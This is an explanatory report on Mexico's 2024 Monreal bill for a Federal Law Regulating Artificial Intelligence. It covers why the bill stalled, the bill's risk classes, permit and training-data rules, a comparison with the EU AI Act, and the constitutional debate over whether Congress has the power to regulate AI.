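# Mexico's 2024 Monreal Bill for a Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence

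## What was the Monreal bill, and why did it not become law?

The Monreal bill was a proposed Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence (*Ley Federal que Regula la Inteligencia Artificial*) that Ricardo Monreal Ávila, a senator from Mexico's governing party, Morena, put forward in early 2024. It sorted AI systems by the harm they could cause, as the European Union's AI Act does. Companies would have needed permission from the telecommunications regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), before offering an AI system in Mexico, and would have risked fines of up to 10% of their annual income. There is no sign that the bill ever reached a vote. The three-year congressional term in which Monreal proposed it ended on 31 August 2024, and Mexico closed the IFT the following year.

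### How an initiative becomes law

A federal law must pass both chambers of Mexico's Congress, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies. The process starts when someone entitled to propose laws submits an initiative, a complete draft that opens with a statement of reasons. *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Madero Muñoz, 2023), an earlier Senate initiative on AI, follows the usual form. The senator addresses the text to the president of the Senate's governing board and cites the Senate's rules and Article 71 of the Constitution, which lets members of Congress propose laws.

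The board then refers the initiative to one or more committees. For example, an AI bill that a Morena senator presented on 11 February 2026 went to joint committees, including the one on legislative studies, according to the law firm Basham. The committees are supposed to produce a report (*dictamen*) approving, amending or rejecting the text, and the full chamber normally votes only once it has that report. Most initiatives from individual members stop in committee.

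A bill that passes the first chamber goes to the second, which studies it afresh. For example, Viveros (2026), in *Labor bureau ban proposed in Mexico's Federal Labor Law*, describes a bill that the Senate approved on 24 March 2026 and the Chamber of Deputies then had to consider before it could be signed into law. If both chambers agree, the president either publishes the law or sends it back with objections.

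### Monreal and his models

Monreal had more influence than most sponsors. He had led Morena's senators from 2018 until mid-2023, when he gave up the post to compete for the party's presidential nomination, which Claudia Sheinbaum won. An ordinary federal law requires only a majority in both chambers, which Morena and its allies had on paper.

The bill was "greatly inspired by the EU and Chile proposals", according to *Bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico*, a client note from Basham (Athié Cervantes, Buerón Valenzuela and colleagues, 2024). The Chilean influence was itself largely European, since the text of Chile's bill 15869-19 says it takes the European regulation as its basis (Diario Constitucional, 2024). Chile's second and better-known AI bill, also built on risk categories, dates from May 2024, too late for Monreal to have copied it (OECD, *Bill Regulating Artificial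 Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

Plaza de Armas' *Regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el mundo*, a first-person newspaper column from the spring of 2024 that Monreal almost certainly wrote, indicates the motive for the bill. The writer argues that AI had existed for years, but that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 was the turning point because it put AI on everyone's phone and brought risks to personal data, democracy and security. He closely follows the European Parliament's vote of 13 March 2024 (523 in favour, 46 against, 49 abstentions) and welcomes a resolution on AI that the United Nations General Assembly had just adopted. The tone is fairly calm, and he sees the state's job as creating the legal conditions for AI to drive development. He ends by saying that he has made a proposed AI law for Mexico public and invites comments.

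### Three dates for one bill

Published accounts disagree about when Monreal introduced the bill. Athié Cervantes and colleagues give Tuesday 27 February 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence, including AI authority governance*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, gives 28 February. García Giorgana, Careaga and colleagues (2024), in *Mexico*, a country guide by the law firm Galicia Abogados, give 2 April. The accounts' wording doesn't explain the difference, since "presented", "introduced" and "filed" could all describe the same act.

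The one-day gap in February hardly matters. The April date is harder to explain, because the bill must have appeared earlier. Basham's note on its main provisions is dated 5 March. Monreal may have released the text at the end of February, taken comments for a month and formally submitted it on 2 April. The column is consistent with this, since it was written after the UN resolution of 21 March and its writer was still inviting comments on a "propuesta de ley" (proposed law). But a senator can also invite comments on an initiative already submitted. The Senate's gazette, which publishes initiatives as the chamber receives them, is the authoritative source for the date, but "early 2024" is accurate in any case.

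### What Congress did with it

As far as anyone has reported, Congress did very little with the bill after it was introduced. García Giorgana and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that Congress had not discussed it. Digital Policy Alert lists only its introduction and gives its status as "under deliberation", with no mention of a committee, hearing, committee report or vote. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a comparison of European and Mexican rules by the public affairs firm Boutique Asuntos Públicos, used the Legislative Information System, the Mexican interior ministry's database of initiatives. It found that none of the prominent AI initiatives of the 65th Legislature (2021–2024), including Monreal's, had become law.

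The bill most likely stopped in committee, and nobody seems to have voted it down. The end of a legislature doesn't reject a bill either. In the Senate, initiatives that committees have not reported on generally pass to the committees of the next legislature, which can take them up or have them archived, and old files accumulate until someone clears them. This would explain why Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a guide whose Mexican chapter comes from the law firm White & Case, still counted the Monreal bill among those "in the analysis stage" in May 2025, nine months after the legislature that received it had ended. The bill is probably best described as dormant since then. Digital Policy Alert lists it as "under deliberation", but that label is not evidence that anyone is discussing it.

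Compliance websites often refer to a pending Mexican "Federal Law" on AI, which may not be the Monreal bill. For example, the law firm Morrison Foerster's tracker, current into 2026, lists the Federal Law for the Ethical, Sovereign, and Inclusive Development of Artificial Intelligence, introduced on 22 April 2025, but not the Monreal bill.

### Why it stalled

García Giorgana and colleagues attribute the bill's failure to the presidential election, and the timing gives that explanation a good deal of support. Campaigning began on 1 March 2024, and Mexicans voted on 2 June for a president and every seat in both chambers. The last ordinary session of the 65th Legislature closed on 30 April. That left nine weeks from 27 February, or four from 2 April, for the bill to pass through committee and floor votes in both chambers. The European Union took almost three years to bring its AI Act from the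 Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, to a parliamentary vote.

Congress still passed legislation during the election campaign. In late April, both chambers approved a law creating a new pension fund that President Andrés Manuel López Obrador wanted before leaving office. The same majority could have advanced an AI bill if it had wanted to. Madero Muñoz's initiative, dated 28 November 2023, had an extra three months and the whole spring session ahead of it, but the added time evidently made no difference, and it got no further than Monreal's. The comparison is limited because Madero Muñoz belonged to a small independent group and had far less influence than Monreal.

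The end of the legislature only partly explains why the bill did not become law, because it does not explain why the bill had not passed in the months before. Avila (2024), in *VI Informe de Actividades Legislativas*, a senator's report on her own work, summarises a draft decree that sets the end of the deputies' term at 31 August 2024, and García Giorgana and colleagues expected the new Congress to sit from 1 September. Pending bills were cut off at that point, and Monreal, the bill's sponsor, moved from the Senate to the Chamber of Deputies.

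Competition from rival bills is an even weaker explanation. García Giorgana and colleagues counted more than 35 bills on AI, most of them on side issues such as new crimes, while Chambers cites a count by Mexico's national university of 58 between 2020 and July 2024. The most prominent bills would have put different bodies in charge: an ethics council, a new autonomous agency, the copyright institute or, in Monreal's bill, the IFT. But no rival bill prevailed. If competition had been the main obstacle, committees would probably have tried to merge the bills or choose between them, and none of the accounts mentions such an attempt.

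On 15 May 2024 Senator Alejandra Lagunes presented a competing plan, the National Agenda for Artificial Intelligence for 2024–2030, produced by an alliance of experts from several fields. It agreed with Monreal that rules should depend on risk, but it recommended that a new National Digital Agency with its own AI office coordinate the government's work, rather than giving the central role to a telecommunications regulator. García Giorgana and colleagues describe this agenda, not the Monreal bill, as the roadmap for future regulation. It came two weeks after the session closed, so it cannot have blocked the bill in the spring, but it gave the next Congress a reason to start from a different proposal.

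The remaining explanation, the government's priorities, looks like the best one, though the evidence is circumstantial. On 5 February 2024, before any of the three dates given for Monreal's bill, López Obrador had sent Congress a package of constitutional reforms, one of which would abolish the IFT and several other autonomous regulators. Monreal was proposing to give large new powers to a body that his president was trying to close. That would have made the bill awkward for Morena to adopt, though no account reports that the party's leaders held it back for this reason.

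White & Case's lawyers, writing in Chambers, attribute the inaction on AI bills in general to the reorganisation of the federal government and the lack of a defined national AI strategy. The reorganisation dates from November 2024, so it could explain why the new Congress did not act on the bill, but not why the previous one didn't. The lack of a strategy applies to both periods, but it is hard to test as a cause because Congress regularly legislates on subjects for which Mexico has no strategy.

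Monreal's later actions suggest that he gave up on this particular bill, though not on legislating on AI. In the new legislature he led Morena's deputies, and the Cámara de Diputados' *Diario de los Debates* (2025) lists him as president of the Political Coordination Board, the committee of party leaders that negotiates the chamber's agenda. Few people in Mexico were better placed to revive the 2024 text. Instead, his next move on AI, in February 2025, was to propose a short amendment to the constitutional article that lists the powers of Congress. A year later he was still arguing that the time had come to legislate on AI, as the Cámara de Diputados (2026) reported.

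### The end of the IFT

Anyone reviving the bill would now have to rewrite it, because it relied on the former Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT). A 2013 reform had written the IFT into the Constitution as an autonomous body that answered neither to the president nor to any ministry. It licensed telephone, internet and broadcasting companies, managed the radio spectrum and policed competition in those markets. None of these duties concerned AI, but García Giorgana and colleagues note that people saw the IFT as the natural regulator for the field because of its technical knowledge. Monreal's bill added a National AI Commission of scientists to advise the institute.

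The IFT was abolished in stages, which summaries often conflate. Amendments published on 28 November 2024 created the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency (ATDT) by turning a unit of the president's office into a full government department. Chambers treats the ATDT as Mexico's telecommunications regulator from that month, which is too early because the Constitution still provided for the IFT. The constitutional reform that removed the IFT was published in the official gazette on 20 December 2024, but the institute kept operating until Congress could pass a new telecommunications law and set up a replacement.

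The government's first draft of that law, in April 2025, gave most of the power to the ATDT. According to Galicia Abogados' *Reforma en materia de telecomunicaciones*, the agency would write the detailed rules on net neutrality and could assign spectrum to the federal government without a public tender. Critics disliked this concentration of power. The Universidad La Salle's *Comentarios a la iniciativa de ley en materia de telecomunicaciones y radiodifusión* approved of much of the draft, but its first objection was that an agency under the president's command would replace an autonomous regulator. Senate committees held public discussions, including one on 8 May recorded in the Senado de la República's *Conversatorio de análisis Telecomunicaciones* (2025), and Congress changed the design.

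The final law, published on 16 July 2025, left policy with the ATDT and gave licensing, supervision and penalties to a new five-member Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (CRT). The CRT is part of the ATDT, though the law gives it technical independence. Competition cases went to another new body, the National Antimonopoly Commission. The IFT closed in October 2025, once the CRT was in place.

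A legislator could replace the IFT with the CRT or the ATDT in Monreal's text, but that would be an important change. It would move the power to approve or refuse AI systems from a regulator that the president could not instruct to one inside the federal executive.

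## What would the bill have required, and of whom?

The Monreal bill would have applied to companies, including foreign ones, that developed or provided AI systems for use in Mexico. They would have had to get the IFT's permission before launch, meet stricter duties for riskier systems, and obtain consent for some of their training data. The most dangerous systems would have been banned. Summaries by law firms, a compliance company and Digital Policy Alert all give this outline but differ on whether every system needed permission or only high-risk ones.

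### Who and what the law would have covered

According to Athié Cervantes and colleagues, a foreign provider could have come under the law either by offering services in Mexico or by generating information that someone used in Mexico. The second condition is broader. Under it, a credit-scoring company in Texas with no Mexican customers might have been covered if an American bank passed its scores to a branch in Monterrey. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

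FairNow's *Overview* (2024), a guide by a seller of AI compliance software, lists users as well as developers and providers among those the bill would have covered. If so, a business that only bought an AI system could have had duties under the bill, though nearly all the duties FairNow lists fall on developers and providers.

The definition of an AI system matters more because it determines how much software the law would have covered. García Giorgana and colleagues quote the bill as defining AI systems as those that "involve the use and exploitation of information technologies to create computer programs" able to perform calculations, operations, research or reasoning comparable to those of the human mind. They call this very similar to the European definition, but the wording doesn't support that.

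The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. The OECD's definition, which Senator Lagunes's National Agenda adopted, also requires inference. Monreal's definition has no such requirement and depends only on what a program can do. It could therefore have covered payroll programs and spreadsheets, which perform calculations comparable to an accountant's. The IFT could have read "comparable" more strictly, as close to general human intelligence, but then a system that only recognises faces might have escaped the law.

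The wording probably comes from the Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary, which defines artificial intelligence as the scientific discipline that creates computer programs whose operations are comparable to those of the human mind. That would explain the odd phrase about using information technologies "to create computer programs", which suits a field of research better than a product on sale.

Monreal's bill shares this problem with other Mexican AI bills, whose definitions are often too broad or vague, according to a later Legal 500 guide to Mexico. Some sponsors have since moved closer to the European text. The definition in Guerra Mena's *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), for example, refers to adaptability, objectives and the production of outputs from inputs.

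### The three risk classes

The bill sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including prohibition of goods and services*, a system posed an unacceptable risk if it could cause severe physical or psychological harm, or if it used biometric identification (recognising people by features such as their face or fingerprints) without consent. The bill would have banned anyone from selling, distributing or using such a system.

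The first test appears to be very broad. Surgical robots and the software that steers cars can both cause severe physical harm, but Monreal almost certainly did not want to ban either. The bill would have needed some limit, such as counting only harm that remains likely after normal precautions.

The line between high and low risk is harder to determine. FairNow lists duties for each class but doesn't say which uses belong in it, and neither do Basham's lawyers or Digital Policy Alert. The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in a long annex, including exam grading and border control. García Giorgana and colleagues describe the Monreal bill as a shorter version of the European regulation, and it may have left out such a list. Without one, the IFT would have had to classify systems case by case, and companies would have had trouble predicting the result.

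### Which systems needed permission?

Athié Cervantes and colleagues write that providers would have needed prior authorisation from the IFT to offer AI systems in Mexico, even free ones. They mention no exception for low-risk systems, so on their reading the maker of a free chess app would have needed authorisation. FairNow, however, describes approval before launch as a duty for high-risk systems only.

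Basham's reading is more likely to be right, because it comes from Mexican lawyers who wrote specifically about authorisation and explicitly included free services. FairNow's page is dated 27 February 2024, the day on which Basham says Monreal presented the bill. The page is also tentative about other important provisions, saying that the bill does not specify the scale of fines and attributing the 10% figure to "some reports". FairNow may have filled gaps with EU requirements, since the EU also reserves its main checks for high-risk systems.

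Two other brief accounts weakly support Basham's. The title of Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including authorisation requirement for AI systems* doesn't limit the requirement to high-risk systems. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a survey of AI policy outside the main powers, reports that the bill required regulatory approval before deployment and doesn't limit this to one class of system. However, it relies on an earlier summary, so it adds only a little evidence.

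### Duties, training data and labels

FairNow gives the fullest account of providers' duties and is the only source for several of them. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to assess them thoroughly and arrange human oversight, which FairNow takes to mean qualified staff who supervise the system and can step in. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including testing requirement* corroborates the assessment requirement. Low-risk systems would have had to meet basic standards of monitoring and transparency. Providers in every permitted class would have had to keep monitoring their systems after launch and tell users they were dealing with AI.

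The bill's rules on training data went further than the EU's. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including copyright protection regulation*, Article 21 covered systems that use large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) trained on other people's data. Developers and providers of these systems would first have had to get consent from the holders of intellectual property rights in that data and sign an agreement with them. In the EU, a developer may generally train on works it can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs.

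If the two sides couldn't agree within 90 days, Article 22 would have let the developer or provider ask the IFT to mediate and decide. The IFT would have had 120 days from learning of the disagreement, so a single dispute could have lasted seven months. The procedure resembles one the IFT already used when telephone companies couldn't agree on terms for connecting their networks. But those disputes involved few companies, whereas a language model learns from the work of millions of writers.

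The bill would also have required the IFT to consider international best practices on the use of copyrighted works. Those practices would have given the IFT little guidance, because countries disagree about whether training AI on such works requires permission. Japan allows most AI training without it, and American courts have been deciding the question case by case.

Digital Policy Alert describes Article 21 as applying only to language models. An illustrator whose drawings were used to train an image generator might therefore have had no claim under it, unless the generator also used a language model.

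Article 18 would have required anyone registering a work for intellectual property protection to state whether AI had generated all or part of it. This duty was much narrower than those in the EU AI Act, which requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Article 18 would not have required someone who spread a fake video of a candidate to disclose it, since people who make such videos don't register them.

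### The regulator and its penalties

The IFT, Mexico's telecommunications regulator, would have granted permits, supervised providers, settled disputes over training data and punished violations. The National AI Commission could only have advised it.

According to FairNow, the IFT could have issued warnings for minor violations, fined companies for more significant ones and suspended systems in severe or repeated cases. Athié Cervantes and colleagues don't say whether the 10% ceiling on fines was based on worldwide income or only on income in Mexico, which matters a great deal for a foreign company.

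### A worked example

Suppose a company in Spain offers Mexican employers a free online tool that ranks job applicants based on the CVs an employer uploads. The company earns 200 million pesos a year, mostly from customers in Europe.

The law would have applied even though the tool is free, because the company offers a service in Mexico and Mexican employers use the results. The tool also meets the definition of an AI system, since ranking applicants is comparable to what a human recruiter does. It would meet the definition even if it only added up points for degrees and years of experience.

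A tool that ranks job applicants would probably have counted as high risk. Accounts of the bill do not mention hiring, but the bill took its risk classes from Europe, and the Spanish law firm GA_P (2024) explains that the EU AI Act expressly treats recruitment and selection systems as high risk. A ranking tool would probably not have been classed as an unacceptable risk unless it did something more, such as identifying applicants by their faces in interview videos without their consent.

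The company would then have needed the IFT's permission on either reading of the bill. Basham's and FairNow's readings lead to different results only if the IFT classed the tool as low-risk. In that case, the company could have launched it without permission under FairNow's reading but not under Basham's.

Before launch, the company would have had to assess the tool. It might have checked whether the tool ranked women lower if they had taken time off to raise children. It would also have had to arrange human oversight of the rankings and monitor the tool once employers began using it. It would have had to tell users that they were dealing with AI, but it is unclear whether the user is the employer, who operates the tool, or the applicant, who has more at stake but may never see it. If the tool ran on a language model, the company would also have needed agreements covering the model's training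 data, even if another company had trained the model.

If the company launched without permission, it could have been fined up to 10% of its annual income, which would be 20 million pesos if all 200 million of its income counted. If only income from Mexico counted, a company that gave its tool away and sold nothing else there might have had no income on which to base a fine. A rule that covers free services therefore needs to either base the fine on worldwide income or set a fixed minimum.

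### How the bill compares with the EU AI Act

The EU has amended its Act since Monreal copied from it, but the basic design is the same. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, among the EU's binding laws. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Duties for uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

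| | Monreal bill | EU AI Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Programs whose calculations or reasoning are comparable to the human mind's | Systems that infer from input how to produce outputs |
| Risk classes | Unacceptable, high, low or minimal | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal |
| Check before marketing | Permission from the IFT, probably for every system | For high-risk systems, an assessment by the provider or, in some cases, an outside body |
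| Maximum fine | 10% of annual income | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other violations |

The extra European class covers systems such as chatbots, which *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* says have only transparency duties. The EU places no specific duties on minimal-risk systems such as spam filters, which under the Mexican bill would have needed monitoring and, if Basham is right, a permit.

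The bans also differ in how they are defined. The EU Act prohibits particular practices, including social scoring, certain kinds of manipulation and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. The Digital Omnibus added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. The Mexican bill defined its ban by a degree of harm and left the regulator to work out which systems could cause it.

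*The Impact of the Artificial Intelligence Regulation on the Employment Sector* (Mercader Uguina and Velasco Pardo, 2025) distinguishes the AI systems that the EU bans at work from those it considers high risk. The banned systems include software that reads workers' emotions, unless it is used for medical or safety reasons. The accounts of Monreal's bill don't mention a specific ban on such software. Its legality in Mexico would have depended on whether the IFT thought it could cause severe psychological harm.

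The bill's largest difference from the EU's AI Act is that it would have required permission. A company that sells a recruitment tool in the EU will have to test it against the Act's requirements, write technical documentation, declare that the tool complies and enter it in a public database. It will not need a regulator's approval first, though authorities can investigate later. Outside bodies check some systems beforehand, mainly certain biometric ones and AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices. Monreal probably took the idea of a general permit from his other model, Chile's bill 15869-19, which would have had a national AI commission authorise systems.

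Whether the bill's 10% ceiling allows a larger fine than the EU's 7% depends on the company. In the EU, most companies face a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is *higher*, while small and medium-sized ones face whichever is *lower*. The company in the example has a turnover of roughly €10 million a year, so it would normally count as small or medium-sized. For breaking the EU's rules on high-risk systems, it would risk at most 3% of its turnover, or 6 million pesos, compared with 20 million under the Mexican bill. If it belonged to a large corporate group, the EU limit would be at least €15 million, more than its annual turnover.

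### Was prior control a good idea?

According to FairNow, the bill aimed to protect human rights and intellectual property and to advance AI in Mexico. In his public comments, including those the Cámara de Diputados reported in 2026, Monreal has expressed more support for AI legislation in general than for permits.

A better argument for prior control comes from how Mexican law now deals with harm from AI. García Giorgana and colleagues explain that a victim must prove that someone used AI unlawfully or negligently, that real damage followed and that the use of AI directly caused it. They add that Mexican courts have not yet settled how to divide responsibility between developer, user and victim. A job applicant whom the ranking tool wrongly put last would find it very hard to prove any of this, and might not even know the tool existed. A permit would put the burden on the provider, which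 knows the system best, before anyone is harmed.

This argument is convincing for systems that make serious decisions about people, but it doesn't justify making the developer of a chess app apply for a permit. The EU Act's preamble, in the Spanish text published by Civil Mercantil, justifies common rules for high-risk systems as a way to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and most software poses little threat to any of these. The bill's breadth is therefore its most serious weakness. A vague definition does limited damage when it triggers only light duties, but this one would probably have determined which programs were illegal to offer without a permit.

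Cost is a related objection. Athié Cervantes and colleagues warned that a system of authorisations and fines could have an important effect on the development and sale of AI in Mexico. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* reports similar criticism of the EU Act, whose compliance costs weigh most on start-ups. A permit would also add delay, which a large company can withstand more easily than a new one. Discussing a 2026 bill, Basham has since warned more generally that it can be risky to regulate AI before people fully understand its consequences. That objection applies to almost any AI law, since a country that waited for full understanding might never pass one.

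The IFT might also have struggled with the work. García Giorgana and colleagues note that monitoring AI safety takes specialised knowledge and resources that Mexico's existing regulators may lack. The IFT had some relevant experience, as one of its commissioners, Robles Rovalo (2024), reported to colleagues on taking part in the OECD's working group on AI governance. But examining thousands of applications is a different job from discussing policy, and an advisory commission of scientists could have helped with only some of the applications.

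The permit requirement would have been harder to enforce against foreign providers. García Giorgana and colleagues expect most AI developers to be outside Mexico, where even serving legal papers requires international cooperation. The IFT could have fined a company in Guadalajara much more easily than one in Spain or California, so the requirement might have burdened Mexican developers most. Requiring permits only for a published list of high-risk uses would have eliminated most permit applications and kept the protection for job applicants, but the IFT would still have had trouble enforcing its decisions abroad.

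## Does Congress need a constitutional amendment to regulate AI?

Congress probably doesn't need a constitutional amendment to pass a law like the Monreal bill, which mainly dealt with companies offering AI products. It probably does need one to pass a general law, which would also bind states and municipalities. Monreal has sought a general law since 2025. Legislators from every major party have proposed amendments to remove the doubt, but neither chamber appears to have passed one by early December 2026.

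### How the Constitution divides power

Article 73 of the Constitution lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate. Article 124 reserves for the states and Mexico City any power that the Constitution doesn't expressly give to federal officials. Article 73 doesn't mention AI, and Flores Alcántara (2026) found in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México* that this was still true after the amendments published up to 2 June 2026. A state can therefore argue that the power to regulate AI belongs to the states. Flores Alcántara warns that Mexico could end up with 31 definitions of AI, each with its own authority and penalties, for systems that operate across state borders.

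A federal law covers a subject that belongs to the federation. The telecommunications law is one, since states have no say in who gets a licence. A general law divides responsibility for a shared subject among the federation, states and municipalities, and binds all of them. The General Health Law, for instance, gives some health services to the federal ministry and others to the states. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that Congress can issue a general law only when a clause of the Constitution calls for one.

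Article 135 requires amendments to be approved by two-thirds of the members present in each chamber and then by a majority of the 32 local legislatures (those of the 31 states and Mexico City). If all 500 deputies vote, an amendment needs 334 votes, while an ordinary law needs 251. Morena and its two allies had 364 deputies in May 2026, according to the political consultancy Integralia (2026).

An amendment can pass quickly when the majority wants it. A log of federal amendments by CIPES (2026) lists the 2024 reform that introduced elections for judges with an entry date of 11 September, approval on 12 September and publication on 15 September.

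### Which power the Monreal bill relied on

Published accounts of the 2024 bill don't specify which part of Article 73 it invoked. The bill relied on the telecommunications regulator and defined AI in terms of information technologies, so it most likely invoked fraction XVII, which covers telecommunications, broadcasting and "information and communication technologies".

Some of the bill's provisions fit other fractions better. Congress's power over commerce would support the permit for providers, and its power over copyright would support the rule on consent for training data.

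### The case for existing powers

Congress rarely waits for a constitutional amendment that names a technology before regulating it. Its 2018 law on financial technology regulates crowdfunding and virtual currencies, which Article 73 of the Constitution doesn't mention, because fraction X of that article already gave Congress power over financial services. Fraction X also covers commerce and labour throughout the country. Fraction XXXII lets Congress pass whatever laws it needs to carry out its listed powers, but doesn't add new subjects to the list.

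Congress has already used this approach for AI. El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) reported in July that companies had to follow rules on cloning artists and on algorithms at work, although the general law was still pending. Those rules make it hard to argue that Congress can do nothing about AI without an amendment, but they don't prove that a court would uphold a much broader law.

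Congress could regulate the company behind the Spanish recruitment tool in the earlier example under its power over commerce, and private employers that use the tool under its power over labour. If a municipality used the tool to hire staff, Congress would have a weaker case for regulating that use, because states pass the employment laws for their own and their municipalities' workers.

Policing raises a similar problem. Under the Monreal bill's ban on biometric identification without consent, the IFT could probably have stopped a company from selling such a system to a state police force, but it is less clear whether the IFT could have punished the force for using one it already had. The argument that Congress can rely on its existing powers is therefore strong for the market but weak for state and local government, where an error can deprive someone of their liberty or a public benefit.

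One existing clause, Fraction XXIX-F, might support even a general law. It lets Congress legislate on science, technology and innovation, and set general bases for coordination among the federation, states and municipalities. AI is plainly a technology, but the clause ties this coordination to consolidating the national system of science, technology and innovation. That purpose fits research funding and university partnerships much better than bans, permits and fines.

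Some legislators have proposed AI laws without waiting for an amendment. Senator Guerra Mena submitted a complete general law on AI in December 2025, when the Constitution still gave Congress no express power over the subject. Submitting a bill doesn't test its constitutionality, so this is evidence of little more than one senator's confidence.

### The case for an express grant

Monreal made the fullest argument for an amendment in the statement of reasons for his bill of 19 February 2025, published in Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), the Chamber of Deputies' gazette. He starts from the principle of legality, under which an authority may do only what the law empowers it to do. He then argues that three fractions of Article 73 are each too narrow. In his reading, the commerce fraction covers only trade in AI, the information technology fraction covers only part of what AI is, and the science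 fraction is mainly about investment, technology transfer and the production of knowledge. He warns that if Congress legislated without an amendment, opponents could challenge the law and courts could declare it unconstitutional.

Monreal concedes that Congress can regulate trade in AI and AI as an information technology. If so, it can already regulate most of what his 2024 bill covered.

Monreal's argument that AI goes beyond information technology is also weak. He takes his definition of information technology from a university's website and his definition of AI from the website of Repsol, a Spanish oil company. The university's definition includes software, so it covers AI systems. The 2024 bill's definition also makes it harder for him to treat the two as separate subjects.

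His argument is stronger when applied to a single comprehensive law. AI can affect privacy, discrimination, policing and public services, and a law assembled from several narrow powers may have gaps between them. In March 2025, Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, made the more cautious point that opponents could challenge AI legislation more easily without a clear delegation of authority. This claim about risk is easier to defend than the claim that Congress has no power.

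Monreal mentions two procedures for challenging the law. In an action of unconstitutionality, 33% of the members of either chamber, among others, can ask the Supreme Court to strike down a new law. The 136 deputies outside the governing coalition fall short of the 165 they would need. The other procedure, the *amparo*, is open to anyone whom a law harms, and a company facing a fine of 10% of its income would have a strong reason to use it. A successful *amparo* protects only the company that brought it, so the law could apply to some providers and not others. States could also sue through a third procedure, which Monreal doesn't mention, for disputes between levels of government.

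Sanmiguel Sánchez (2025), in *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto*, makes the most convincing case for an amendment because her claim is the most modest. A senator from the conservative National Action Party (PAN), she notes that the previous legislature had already debated whether the federation could legislate on AI, and says it is better to remove any doubt. One can accept this and still think Congress has enough power to pass a federal law. But she also wants certainty about what belongs to the federation and what to the states, and that would take more than adding AI to a list of subjects.

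### The proposed amendments

Legislators have made at least eight proposals since 2023. Most would put AI into fraction XVII, next to telecommunications.

| Proposal | Power it would give Congress | Deadline for legislation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators from several parties, reported 30 September 2023 | AI, cybersecurity and "neurorights" | None reported | No vote reported |
| Velázquez Flores (PRD), May 2024 | AI, with a role for each level of government | None reported | Sent to committee; no vote reported |
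| Monreal (Morena), 19 February 2025 | AI, in fraction XVII | General law within 180 days | Sent to committee; no vote reported |
| Sanmiguel (PAN), March 2025 | AI, in fraction XVII | None | No vote reported |
| Reyes de la Torre (Citizens' Movement), 23 July 2025 | Development, use and regulation of AI, in a new fraction | General law within 180 days | Sent to committee; no vote reported |
| Ávila and 16 other deputies, 6 August 2025 | Development and use of AI, in fraction XVII | Necessary changes within one year | Sent to committee; no vote reported |
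| Moya and Döring (PAN), 20 November 2025 | AI, in fraction XVII | Necessary laws within 180 days | Sent to committee; no vote reported |
| Jiménez (Morena), 6 August 2026 | Use and implementation of AI systems, in fraction XVII | None reported | Presented during the recess; no vote reported |

The question of whether Congress has the power to regulate AI came up before the Monreal bill, in a 2023 proposal. MVS Noticias' *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (2023) named sponsors of the proposal from Morena, the PAN, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and a small independent group. "Neuroderechos", or neurorights, are protections for mental privacy and brain data.

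Velázquez Flores, a deputy from the centre-left PRD, offered the wording best suited to a general law. Cámara de Diputados' *Piden facultar al Congreso de la Unión para expedir leyes* (2024) quotes it as allowing laws that set the bases "on which" the federation, states and municipalities act within their own powers. The quoted sentence breaks off before its verb and would have needed repair, but the intention for the three levels of government to share authority over AI is clear. The proposal went to the Constitutional Points committee, which handles amendments, during the 2024 election campaign.

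Monreal's 2025 amendment is much shorter. It inserts "inteligencia artificial" after information and communication technologies in fraction XVII. According to the Cámara de Diputados' *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2025), a staff note on the bill, Congress would have 90 calendar days to bring existing laws into line and 180 to pass a General Law on the Use of Artificial Intelligence.

The amendment's wording doesn't fit this plan very well. Fraction XVII lists federal subjects, such as broadcasting, and doesn't tell Congress to share them with the states. Adding AI to the list might therefore remove the states' authority over it, while the deadline requires a law that shares that authority with them. The deadline would probably authorise the general law, because it would be part of a constitutional decree. But it would be unclear whether a state could still pass its own rules, for example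 on how its schools use AI.

Sanmiguel's proposal adds the same two words to the same fraction as Monreal's. She dated it 11 February 2025, eight days before he presented his, although the Senate stamped it in March. The government and its main opponents proposed nearly identical amendments at about the same time.

Reyes de la Torre's bill would have given AI its own fraction, which avoids treating it as a branch of telecommunications, but the bill doesn't define what states and municipalities could do either. The chamber's *Análisis técnico preliminar* (2025) of the bill shows that she also wanted universities, industry and civil society to take part in writing the general law.

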